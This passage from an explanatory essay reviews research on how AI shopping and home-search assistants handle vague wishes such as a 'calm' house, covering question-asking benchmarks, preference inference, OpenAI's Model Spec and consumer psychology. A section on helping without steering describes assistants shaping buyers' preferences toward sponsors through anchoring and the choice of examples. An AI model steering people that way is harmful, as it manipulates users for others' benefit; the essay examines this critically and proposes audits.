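| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |

These figures imply that asking added about 14 points in total, so the agents would have scored about 35 without asking anything. That is roughly 70% of their score with unlimited questions, which is good evidence for inference. But a single question gained about half of what unlimited asking added, so it would be a mistake to ask nothing.

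Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. The researchers also adapted the value-of-information method that Dong and colleagues had tested successfully, but it didn't reduce the demand at all. A better method had the model check each question against a record of what the user had said and what the agent had found, then send, replace or drop it. Under the same caps, this reduced the demand by a further 13% and lowered the average score by 0.8 points. The check removed 20% of the questions that scored 4 or less for value, but only 5% of those that scored 8 or more.

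Models also differ greatly in how much they gain by asking questions. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued each unit of attention at three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. As models get better at choosing questions, developers should let them ask more.

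To check the cost formula, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing which model had produced them. In half of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their judgments 73.6% of the time, but the number of words in the questions matched only 56.7% of the time, not much better than chance. People seem to mind pointless questions more than long ones. However, two people reading other people's customer-service chats are a small sample, and a buyer may be more patient with questions about their own home.

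The results are less encouraging for the shopping task, which is closest to the couple's search. Each simulated shopper held back 7.1 requirements on average, and even agents with no cap learned only 31.1% of them. The review step made this slightly worse, because the models mistook options listed on a product page for things the shopper wanted. A home-search assistant could make the same mistake by concluding that the couple wanted two bedrooms because nearly every listing near the station had two.

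Patience also varies from person to person. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who differed in how they liked to work with an agent, including how often they wanted it to check with them. Language models rated the user experience 7.6% higher when agents adapted to these preferences. The couple's assistant could start with one question and ask more only if they answer it readily.

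### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the principles in the February 2025 version. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants. Its example was an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." This is close to Horvitz's reasoning about the consequences of wrong guesses.

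OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, giving inference more prominence. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should shape a model's understanding of what someone prefers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added a principle about helping users understand and decide for themselves, which could weigh against inferring.

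The advice on asking has probably not changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI also admits that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

The new Spec limits what a model may reveal from memory. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT should not mention the user's pregnancy, confided in another conversation. Couples who search together could run into the same problem. If the husband has told ChatGPT privately that he may change jobs, a shortlist built around the new office could reveal this to his wife. The assistant can't both act on that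 guess and state it openly, so it should ask the couple where each of them expects to be working.

### Whose taste fills the gap

When neither the request nor the history settles a choice, a model still has to pick something, and it may follow its own habits. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five fairly small models choose between two numbers below 1,000, two common American first names or two invented city names, with no right or wrong answer. Each model saw about 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders and with 50 different wordings of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", which produced around 20,000 choices per model for each kind.

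The models' choices followed clear and similar patterns. They chose the larger of two numbers between 70% and 79% of the time. Given two names, they chose the one more popular for babies born in 2020 in 65% to 75% of cases, but the one more popular in 1960 in only 34% to 42%. When just one of the names began with a vowel, four of the models chose that name about 75% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time.

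Small changes in wording could strengthen or reverse a model's preference. When the researchers asked which item the model would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned heavily towards alphabetical order, which is understandable, but other wordings had effects that nobody could explain. The same model had also written the list of cities, theme by theme, and it then preferred some of its themes to others, favouring ancient and mythological cities over those named after medieval trades. Several of the methods for deciding when to ask have a model list the possible meanings of a request and then score each one, so a similar bias could affect which meaning of "calm" scores highest.

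Blumer and colleagues didn't test houses, and larger models may behave differently. If models do consistently favour certain kinds of home, any one buyer would find it hard to notice, because each house on the shortlist would look reasonable. A city's hundreds of estate agents have different tastes, but when thousands of buyers rely on a handful of models that favour similar homes, the models could steer many of them towards the same houses. A developer can partly test for this by shuffling the listings, rewording the instructions and checking whether the shortlist changes.

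Inferences from group averages are open to a similar objection. Suppose that 70% of buyers who write "calm" mean a quiet street. An assistant that always assumes this will send the other 30% the wrong houses. If it uses a buyer's race or family situation to choose the average, it may also steer them, as some models did with buyers in Chicago.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, argue that an assistant should therefore keep track of where each guess came from. It might be 70% sure that the couple want a quiet street because most buyers do, or because seven of the ten homes they saved are on quiet streets. If the guess is based on most buyers, the assistant knows almost nothing about this couple, and one question could settle the matter. If it is based on the saved homes, the couple may like both kinds of street, and more questions might never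 produce a firmer answer. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant should then take an action that is likely to be right and that it can reverse. They haven't tested the idea in an experiment.

They also point out that a shared assistant can mistake the person it observes most for the whole household. If the nurse does all the typing, the assistant will learn a lot about noise but nothing about her husband's wish for privacy. It should ask a partner directly when it doesn't know what that partner wants, but if it knows that the two disagree, it should show them the disagreement, since more data about either of them won't resolve it.

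### Guessing where mistakes are cheap

Someone who favours inference can accept most of these objections and limit the guessing to what is easy to undo. The assistant could then use the nurse's calendar to rank quieter houses higher, but not to remove noisier ones. Before excluding a house for not being "close enough to town", it should ask the buyer which part of town they mean.

The assistant can also search before it asks. Running the search once for each plausible meaning of "calm" and "town" takes little effort and shows whether the choice of meaning affects the shortlist. If taking "town" to mean the nurse's hospital instead of the station replaces most of the list, the assistant knows to ask the buyers which they mean, and it can show them a house from each list to make the choice easier.

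A shortlist is not always easy to revise, however. The couple can dismiss a listing in a minute, but visiting three unsuitable houses takes up a Saturday, and the house they would have liked may sell in the meantime. They can also correct only the guesses they notice. An assistant that infers the couple's criteria should therefore check its most doubtful guesses with them before they start booking visits, even if it didn't do so before making the first list.

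## The case for helping buyers form their preferences

Whether an assistant asks questions or guesses, it assumes that the couple already want something definite. Suppose it asks the husband how much light he would give up for more privacy. He has only rented flats and has never had to trade one for the other, so he may have no preference to report. He will probably answer anyway, and the assistant will search for whatever he says. If his answer is little better than a coin toss, asking the question did not help, as in the earlier calculation with unreliable answers.

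On this third view, the assistant should first help him work out what he prefers by showing him homes and explaining things he doesn't know about.

### How people build preferences while choosing

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that shoppers often lack well-defined preferences. People can process only so much information, so they construct preferences as they choose, using strategies that depend on the task. Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, describe two of these strategies. A buyer can score every option on every feature, multiply each score by the feature's importance and add up the results. Or the buyer can discard every option that falls short on the most important feature, then do the same with the next feature until one option is left. The second strategy is much less work, so the couple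 might use it on a list of 200 houses and the first on a list of five. The length of the list could then affect which house they prefer.

Some of the best evidence that people construct their preferences comes from an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, which Slovic describes in *The Construction of Preference*. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, people priced the second higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second. According to Slovic, setting a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while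 choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding but confirmed it. Later researchers removed the effect in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent, but house buyers get hardly any repetition.

The same thing happens without gambling. Asked to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied the choice most of the first group made. The couple might likewise choose a quiet house over a cheaper one, then name a price for quiet that implies the opposite choice, and neither answer would be better evidence of what they really want.

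Slovic includes homes and cars among the purchases for which people build their preferences on the spot. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019), in *Poorly Thought-Out Values*, treat this as a measurement problem, since small changes in a question can change the answer when the subject is complex and unfamiliar. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed that people who run surveys on such subjects should help respondents build sound preferences, as architects would, rather than try to dig up existing ones like archaeologists.

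The couple do have some preferences already. The nurse knows she can't work without sleep, and different wording is unlikely to change that. Preference construction matters more for trade-offs they have never faced and features they have never heard of.

### What a question can't reach

Economists sort product features by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge search features before buying and experience features after use, but they may never be able to judge credence features with any confidence. Phillip Nelson distinguished the first two in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the third in 1973. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses the same terms for what a buyer needs before forming a preference. For a *search feature*, the buyer only needs to be asked, because they already know the answer. For an *experience feature*, they need to see examples,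 and for a *credence feature*, they need someone to explain what the feature is and why it matters.

| Kind of feature | What the buyer needs | In the couple's search |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Number of bedrooms, what "town" means, whether $600,000 has to cover repairs |
| Experience | Examples | How much light is enough, how near a facing window can be before they feel watched |
| Credence | An explanation | The sound rating of the bedroom windows, flood risk, the state of a homeowners' association's reserve fund |

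"Full of light" is mostly an experience feature. The couple can't say how many hours of sun they want in the living room, but if the assistant shows them three rooms photographed at noon in winter, they can probably say which are too dark.

"Calm" is harder because it includes all three kinds. The nurse can tell the assistant when she sleeps. Her husband may have to stand in a few kitchens before he knows how much privacy he needs. Neither is likely to know that windows have sound ratings, so asking which rating they want wouldn't help. The assistant could explain that a well-rated window, kept shut, can make a bedroom on a fairly busy road quiet enough to sleep in. The nurse might then accept streets she would have ruled out, or realise that she can't sleep without fresh air.

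The kind depends on the buyer as well as the feature. An acoustic engineer could answer the question about windows immediately.

### Testing assistants on shoppers who don't know what they want

Saracay and colleagues built these ideas into a model of a shopper called CoPref. The simulated shopper starts with preferences about only a few features. Each message from the assistant can add more:

> preferences after a message = preferences before it + features the message unlocks

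A message unlocks a feature only if it mentions the feature in the right way. An example unlocks an experience feature, an explanation unlocks a credence feature, and either of these or a plain question unlocks a search feature. One such mention is enough, and the shopper never forgets or changes a preference.

To check the model against people, the researchers asked 25 volunteers to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. The form asked about ten features, including price, neckline and shoulder style. For each one, people could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature; 44% asked for both examples and explanations, and the rest asked for only one of the two. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for explanations.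 Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

This supports the basic idea, but it doesn't show that the preferences were any good. Anything a volunteer typed after seeing the examples counted as a preference, and the researchers didn't check whether it lasted. They also had no comparison group that just got the same question twice, so some volunteers might have come up with an answer without help. Most volunteers were probably under 30, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

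The larger test, CoShop, used simulated shoppers, each with a hidden target item that a real person had bought from the clothing chain H&M or rated highly on MovieLens or the book site Goodreads. Each catalogue had 100 shoppers and between 26,637 and 39,050 items. The assistant could exchange up to five rounds of messages with the shopper. It then searched the catalogue and wrote a report on five items, and the shopper picked one using only the preferences formed by that point.

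Saracay and colleagues scored the assistant and shopper together, counting a run as a success only if the target was among the five items and the shopper picked it. This measure, *joint accuracy*, penalises an assistant that finds the right item for someone who can't recognise it.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
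| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The models could search well enough when given every preference at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% across the three catalogues under that condition, compared with 27.6% when it had to draw the preferences out. Part of such a drop comes from starting with an incomplete request, but GPT-5.2's average also fell from 57.0% when a question could reveal the buyer's preference for any feature to 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

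GPT-5.2 put the right item of clothing on its list in 65% of runs, but in about one in seven of those runs the shopper chose something else. Carenini and Poole had warned of this problem long before. If an assistant works out someone's preferences with very few questions, they wrote, the person has had no chance to form those preferences and may not understand or accept advice based on them. An assistant that infers preferences could correctly work out that the couple should take the house with the well-rated windows, and they might still dismiss it because it is on a busy road.

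None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features, although their instructions summarized the three kinds of feature. The instructions also included a reminder that the shopper's attention was limited, which may have discouraged explanations. The models asked many questions, but a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were only requests to confirm something already stated. GPT-5.2 stopped talking to the shopper after two rounds in 37% of its conversations. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, used all five rounds and showed more examples, which may be why it did better on films and books.

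The models also described their examples badly, often repeating features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. Unlike a simulated shopper, a tired couple reading about their ninth house won't take in all of a long description, so the assistant would do better to pick out two or three details they haven't considered.

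Access to the shopper's past purchases or ratings didn't help. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 24% with it.

CoShop decides which features need an explanation by comparing how often a person has chosen a feature with how common it is in the catalogue. It treats the ones the person rarely chooses as credence features. This makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers, which is odd because few people need an explanation before they can like an author. The program that parsed the assistants' messages also identified the subject of a question correctly only 74% of the time, so some useful questions probably received no credit.

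A deeper difficulty is that a CoPref shopper's preferences are fixed from the start, and the conversation only makes the shopper aware of them. If the couple are forming their preferences as they look, there is no correct house for an assistant to find, and two good assistants could lead them to different homes. CoShop also has no houses or cars, and newer models have superseded those it tested.

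### Training an assistant to explore

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help people discover what they want from a piece of writing or a drawing. Their simulated user has a hierarchy of wishes, from vague to specific. Someone might start by wanting a poem with an animal in it, then realise that the animal should be a pet, and then that it should be a cat. The simulated user can ask for a cat only after it has recognised the wish for a pet and the assistant has asked about a cat or shown one.

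Options that are close but wrong also help. Each one adds to a running score, and once the score passes a threshold, the user can hint at a wish they were previously unaware of, and later state it. The husband might feel vaguely uneasy in two houses with low hedges, then see one with a walled courtyard and realize what the others lacked.

The training signal counts the wishes that each message brings to light and subtracts a penalty for messages that run on too long:

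> reward = newly discovered wishes − length penalty (at most 1)

On story-writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 45.2 for the wishes it uncovered, while the same model with only a prompt to help users discover their wishes scored 39.0. The trained version also wrote about a third less. Prompting made another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, perform worse because the model mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Offering options at every turn didn't work well either. The most successful version of Qwen alternated between offering several ideas when the user was vague and developing one of them, which could bring out more specific wishes.

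Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If the three groups were the same size, those figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model led the untrained one by one person. The comments are more informative. Some people felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking, but others found its options overwhelming or rather similar.

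The researchers also looked for people who had changed their minds, since their simulated users never do. They found a real reversal in 4 of the 75 conversations (5.3%), such as a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". They may have missed some, because a language model had picked out the conversations for them to check. The sessions also averaged only about 15 minutes. Over a seven-month search, the couple's finances will change and they will visit houses they had been sure they would love, so they will probably reverse themselves more often.

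### Wishes that can't be met, and wishes that arrive late

*ACCORD (2026)* describes a test of assistants on two further complications. Some users want something that doesn't exist, and the assistant has to tell them so and find out what they would accept instead. Others form a wish only when the assistant mentions something, like the runner who hears that a shoe has a carbon-fibre plate and decides to have one. The researchers wrote 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel-booking tasks that mixed these with ordinary unstated wishes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall. Its scores, where 1 means that it satisfied every wish of that kind, were:

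| Kind of wish | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated but flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with an acceptable fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed after the assistant mentions something | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible wishes look easy partly because the assistant got some credit even when it missed them. The design of the tasks can also explain the low score in the last row. The shopping tasks contained only about 35 wishes of that type, and some were very artificial. One simulated shopper wanted protein powder in a tub of exactly 19 servings, but would reveal this only if the assistant mentioned that size. The travel tasks had about 14 options per booking, compared with 1.2 million products in the shopping tasks, so an assistant that described a few options was more likely to mention the right detail.

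In another test, the models had to decide before every step whether they were unsure about anything the user wanted. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every wish in 29.1% of shopping tasks, up from 25.7%, but in only 19% of travel tasks, down from 21%. A check like this can catch things the user has left out, but it isn't much use for things the user hasn't thought of.

The couple may well find that no house in their budget meets all their wishes. Suppose none under $600,000 is quiet, bright, private and within a fifteen-minute walk of the station. If the assistant drops one of these conditions without telling them, it makes the couple's decision for them. It could instead show them the cheapest house that meets all four, at $660,000, alongside two within budget, one a half-hour walk from the station and the other close to it but overlooked by neighbors. The couple may never have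 decided which condition matters least, and these three houses give them a concrete choice.

### "Like this, but quieter"

Programs that helped people form preferences through examples existed long before language models. In *example-critiquing*, the program shows an item and the user asks for a change, such as "like this, but quieter". Carenini and Poole mention an early interface by Shearin and Lieberman that learned what people wanted from how they explored and criticised the options.

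Suppose the assistant shows the couple a $585,000 house, a twelve-minute walk from the station, on a street at 58 decibels. The nurse replies that she likes it but wants somewhere quieter. The assistant looks for houses below 58 decibels and ranks them by how closely they match the first one in everything she didn't criticise. A $590,000 house at 53 decibels, a fourteen-minute walk from the station, would therefore rank above a $450,000 house at 48 decibels that is a fifty-minute walk away. She then criticises the new house, and the process repeats until she has no more complaints.

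The nurse doesn't have to know what 58 decibels means or explain why the first house bothered her. In Biyik and colleagues' film study, having simulated users pick a favourite and then ask for a change of this kind worked better than having them only compare films.

A program that treats every criticism as permanent will soon have no houses left to suggest, so it should let a later remark outweigh an earlier one. Buyers can also only criticize what they can see, and they won't ask for "like this, but with a healthier reserve fund" unless someone has explained what a reserve fund is. The first example has a strong influence because the couple describe every other house by comparison with it.

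### Helping without steering

An assistant that helps people form preferences can also shape those preferences to suit somebody else, even without lying. Slovic describes how people setting a price tend to start from a prominent figure and adjust it imprecisely, so the starting point strongly affects the result. If the first house the couple see costs $690,000, $640,000 may then seem reasonable.

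The selection of examples is harder to notice than their order. According to Slovic, people sometimes simplify a choice by ignoring whatever the options have in common. If all five houses on the list are on noisy streets, the couple may ignore the noise, choose the brightest house, and conclude that light was what they cared about all along.

Companies have a financial reason to steer buyers' preferences. A developer could pay for its new flats to appear among the examples buyers see, and a couple who had never thought about open-plan living might come away believing they had discovered a taste for it. Even without paid placement, a site such as Zillow, which earns most when shoppers connect with its partners, has an interest in showing examples that make people want to book a visit.

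The experiments above can't detect this kind of steering. In CoShop, every preference the shopper forms matches the hidden target, so a persuasive assistant can't give the shopper a wish they shouldn't have. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their simulated users can only discover wishes they were already disposed to have, whereas an assistant would have more influence over what people end up wanting when those people start with no direction.

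An assistant can't avoid the problem by declining to help, because the casino experiment shows that the form of a question affects the answer. A list sorted by price also influences the buyer. Slovic discusses the same difficulty in medicine, where the philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that doctors who explain the options to a patient are helping to construct the patient's preferences. MacLean thought they should do this consciously, without dominating the patient, and in a longer exchange than usual, but he had no simple rules for it.

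Payne, Bettman and colleagues proposed rules they called a building code for preferences. Carenini and Poole summarise it as careful thought, open to inspection and in proportion to the stakes. The code lists common faults in how people form preferences, with remedies for each. One fault is that people avoid thinking about trade-offs, and one remedy is *swing weights*, a technique in which they rate how much it would matter to go from the worst available level of a feature to the best.

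Suppose the houses on offer range from 60 to 50 decibels of noise, from a 30-minute to a 15-minute walk, and from $600,000 to $550,000 in price. The couple give 100 points to the full improvement in noise, 40 to the shorter walk and 50 to the lower price. The price difference is $50,000, so each point is worth $1,000. If each decibel matters equally, a house that is 5 decibels quieter is worth 50 points, and they should be willing to pay $50,000 more for it. The assistant can tell them this and ask whether it sounds right. If it doesn't, they can change the points, and they will have learned something about what they want without a sponsor choosing it for them.

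Carenini and Poole also describe Keeney's *value-focused thinking*, which advises people to settle what they value before they look at the options, so that the options don't shape their values. This seems to conflict with the claim that people need examples to know what they want. But the couple can first write down why they want somewhere calm, before seeing any houses, and then use examples to work out the details. If the assistant keeps that first version, it can later show them how their criteria have changed and which house prompted each change. They might be happy that they discovered courtyards, but less happy that their budget rose by $40,000 after the second listing.

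Companies could also keep payments out of the choice of examples, label any paid listing, shuffle the order, and include at least one house that goes against the direction of the conversation. Buyers can't easily verify any of this from a single search. A regulator or an independent tester could check by randomly giving similar buyers different first examples and comparing the criteria they end up with. If buyers who saw a sponsor's flats first ended up wanting what the sponsor sells, the assistant would be steering them, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

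## The case for leaving the felt judgement to the buyer

Whether an assistant asks questions, makes guesses or shows examples, it ends up searching for a proxy for calm. On the fourth view, some wishes should stay out of the search. The assistant would find houses that fit the couple's budget, have enough bedrooms and are close enough to town, and the couple would walk through them and notice which felt calm. With a car, the assistant would compare prices, crash ratings and running costs, and the buyer would drive it to find out whether it feels solid.

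Jeremy Wacksman, Zillow's chief executive, comes close to this view. Bishop reported in November 2026 that Wacksman expects most people to let AI agents cancel their subscriptions but not hunt for houses for them. Zillow depends on people shopping on its site, so it could lose a great deal if agents browsed for them. It is willing to work with chatbots that send it shoppers, though. RISMedia (2025) reported that people could open Zillow's app inside ChatGPT to search for homes, review financing and contact an estate agent, and that Wacksman called this a "new doorway" to Zillow.

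More than half of the people in the surveys Han reported would buy a home with no human involved, and 82% use AI insights. These figures don't settle whether he is right, because a buyer can do without an estate agent and still want to see the house.

Webster (2026), in *The Pink Skirt Problem*, makes a similar case about ordinary shopping. Webster went online for a blue blazer with a particular cut, fabric and shade in mind, then noticed a pink skirt and bought that instead. An agent told to find blazers would have shown only blazers, and no question could have uncovered a wish for the skirt, because the wish began when Webster saw it. This is a good argument for looking around, but Webster saw the skirt on a screen, so an assistant could have shown it too. Calm is harder for an assistant to show, because the couple can't hear a street from a photograph.

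### Whether people know their own reasons

People may not know why they like something, so criteria built from their explanations could be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe what caused their choices and instead give reasons that sound plausible. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The husband might likewise say he likes a house for its kitchen when he likes it because he saw it last, after three gloomy houses.

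Nisbett and Wilson claimed more than their evidence supported. Wilson admitted in 2002 that the claims had been too sweeping, according to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*. In *The limits of introspection*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader traced their conclusion about an experiment with pills and electric shocks to data they had never published.

In the best recent test, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The two matched closely, with average correlations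 of 0.80 and 0.86 in two versions of the study. About half of the participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

The participants seem to have known something that an outsider couldn't see. When other people studied the choices from the first version and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy, their average correlation was 0.17 lower. The results also surprised the 147 decision scientists whom the researchers asked to predict the correlation. Their average guess was 0.44.

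This supports asking the couple how much they care about size or traffic. But it offers little evidence about calm, because every feature in the study was already labelled in a table. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that haven't been spelled out for them. They also found that only a little over a third of participants correctly reported how they had combined the features.

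### Giving reasons can change the choice

Several experiments suggest that a wrong explanation can do harm by leading people to choose something other than what they liked. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about an unrelated decision. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, the students' ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for those who hadn't analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

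Newell and Shanks, who think the study has become folklore, point to weaknesses in its design. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their views, so they may have mixed up the jams. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to settle anything. Students who had just written that a jam was too tart may also have felt obliged to give it a low rating.

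In a second experiment in the same paper, one closer to house hunting, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Rating everything seemed to make the courses look more alike. An assistant that asks the couple to grade each house on twenty features could have the same effect.

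Agreeing with experts isn't the same as choosing well, since a student may simply like a jam that experts don't. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore measured how people felt about their own choices. They showed 43 female students two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home, with no one watching.

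Of the students who had written about their studies, 20 of 21 (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) of those who had given reasons. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned 40 of the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a combined scale centred on 0, students who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26.

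Wilson and colleagues think the students gave reasons that were easy to put into words. Students who gave no reasons rated the humorous posters below 4 out of 9 on average, yet those who did give reasons found about twice as many for liking them as for disliking them. It is easier to explain why a cat perched on a rope is funny than why a Monet is beautiful. The students talked themselves into liking the cat poster and took it home, but the reasons that had persuaded them then faded.

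That explanation doesn't fit all of the results. Among students who chose an art poster, those who gave reasons were also less satisfied than those who didn't (−0.10 against 0.23), and a change from art to cats can't have caused this. The groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance. The study as a whole is also small, and nobody seems to have repeated it or the jam study with a large sample.

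Christopher Hsee found that people also tend to pick whatever is easiest to justify. In one study, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a bigger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. About two thirds chose the cockroach, but fewer than half expected to enjoy it more. A couple might similarly choose a house with a second bathroom over one with a pleasant hallway, because the bathroom is easier to defend to their parents. An assistant makes this more likely if its comparison table includes the bathrooms but leaves out the hallway.

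These experiments count more against some kinds of question than others. The students had to explain their reactions to particular objects, as the couple would if an assistant asked after each visit why they liked the house. In laddering, the assistant instead asks what a calm home would do for them. The nurse's answer, that she has to sleep in the daytime, doesn't depend on how any house struck her. Wilson and colleagues say that explanations should do no harm when the plausible reasons are few and probably right, as with a can opener. They also cite earlier work in which people who concentrated on a feeling without explaining it did not change their attitudes in this way. An assistant could therefore ask "How calm did it feel?" after a visit without asking why.

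Experience may also reduce the drop in satisfaction that comes with giving reasons. Among students who had taken fewer art courses, those who gave reasons scored −0.54 for satisfaction and the others scored 0.21. Among students who had taken more, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. This finding is tentative because the researchers had course records for only 35 students. Most home buyers are closer to the less experienced group.

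### Sleeping on it

If giving reasons can spoil a choice, perhaps buyers should stop deliberating and let the unconscious mind decide. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that this works best for complex choices such as cars and flats, because conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time. In a well-known experiment, people read about four imaginary cars, each with some good and some bad features. One group then thought about the cars for a few minutes, while another solved anagrams, which kept them from thinking about the cars. The best car was chosen by 60% of the anagram group and 25% of the group that deliberated, the same rate as picking at random.

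The set-up put people who deliberated at a disadvantage. According to The MIT Press Reader, the facts in such experiments appear one at a time, in random order, and people can't look at them again. The experimenters also decide which car is best, sometimes giving cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. When later researchers asked people how much each feature mattered to them, most chose the car their own ratings favoured, whether or not they had deliberated.

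Many laboratories then failed to reproduce the advantage. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with almost 400 people and varied the distracting task, the time allowed and the complexity of the choice. On average, 60% chose the best option, and distraction gave no advantage. They also analysed earlier studies and found that the evidence for unconscious thought came mostly from small samples.

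So the couple shouldn't expect to realise which house is right while distracted by something else, such as a crossword. Sleeping on the decision may still help, because they may be less tired or have time to read the survey. The case for waiting until a viewing to judge whether a house feels calm still holds, because it depends only on the couple being able to perceive something in the house that no listing contains, not on the unconscious being good at calculation.

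### What buyers ask for and what they buy

If viewings reveal so much, buyers should often end up with something other than what they asked for. Inman's *Homebuyers don't always do what they say they will* describes a comparison of 984 home shoppers' plans with the purchases of 8,501 recent buyers in the US. But the shoppers and the buyers were different people, so any gap between plans and purchases could reflect who answered each survey. Also, only 9% of the 93,502 buyers contacted replied.

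A better method is to follow the same people over time. *Intentions to move, residential preferences and mobility behaviour* (de Groot, 2011) linked three large Dutch housing surveys to official records of where the respondents lived over the next two years. About two thirds of those who had intended to move within two years didn't move at all. Among people who wanted to buy their first home, 31% did so, 13% moved to a rented home and the rest didn't move. So about 70% of the would-be buyers who moved bought a home, as they had wanted.

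Much of the mismatch came from people's circumstances rather than from misjudging what they wanted. Would-be owners with low incomes or no job were less likely to buy and more likely to rent. People who hoped to live in a rural area were more likely to move to a town if the rural market was under pressure. Some people who had meant to stay moved because of a separation, a birth or a change of job. Income also partly shaped the wishes recorded in the surveys, since people who earned more were more likely to say they wanted to own. De Groot's records cover ownership and location, though, not light or calm.

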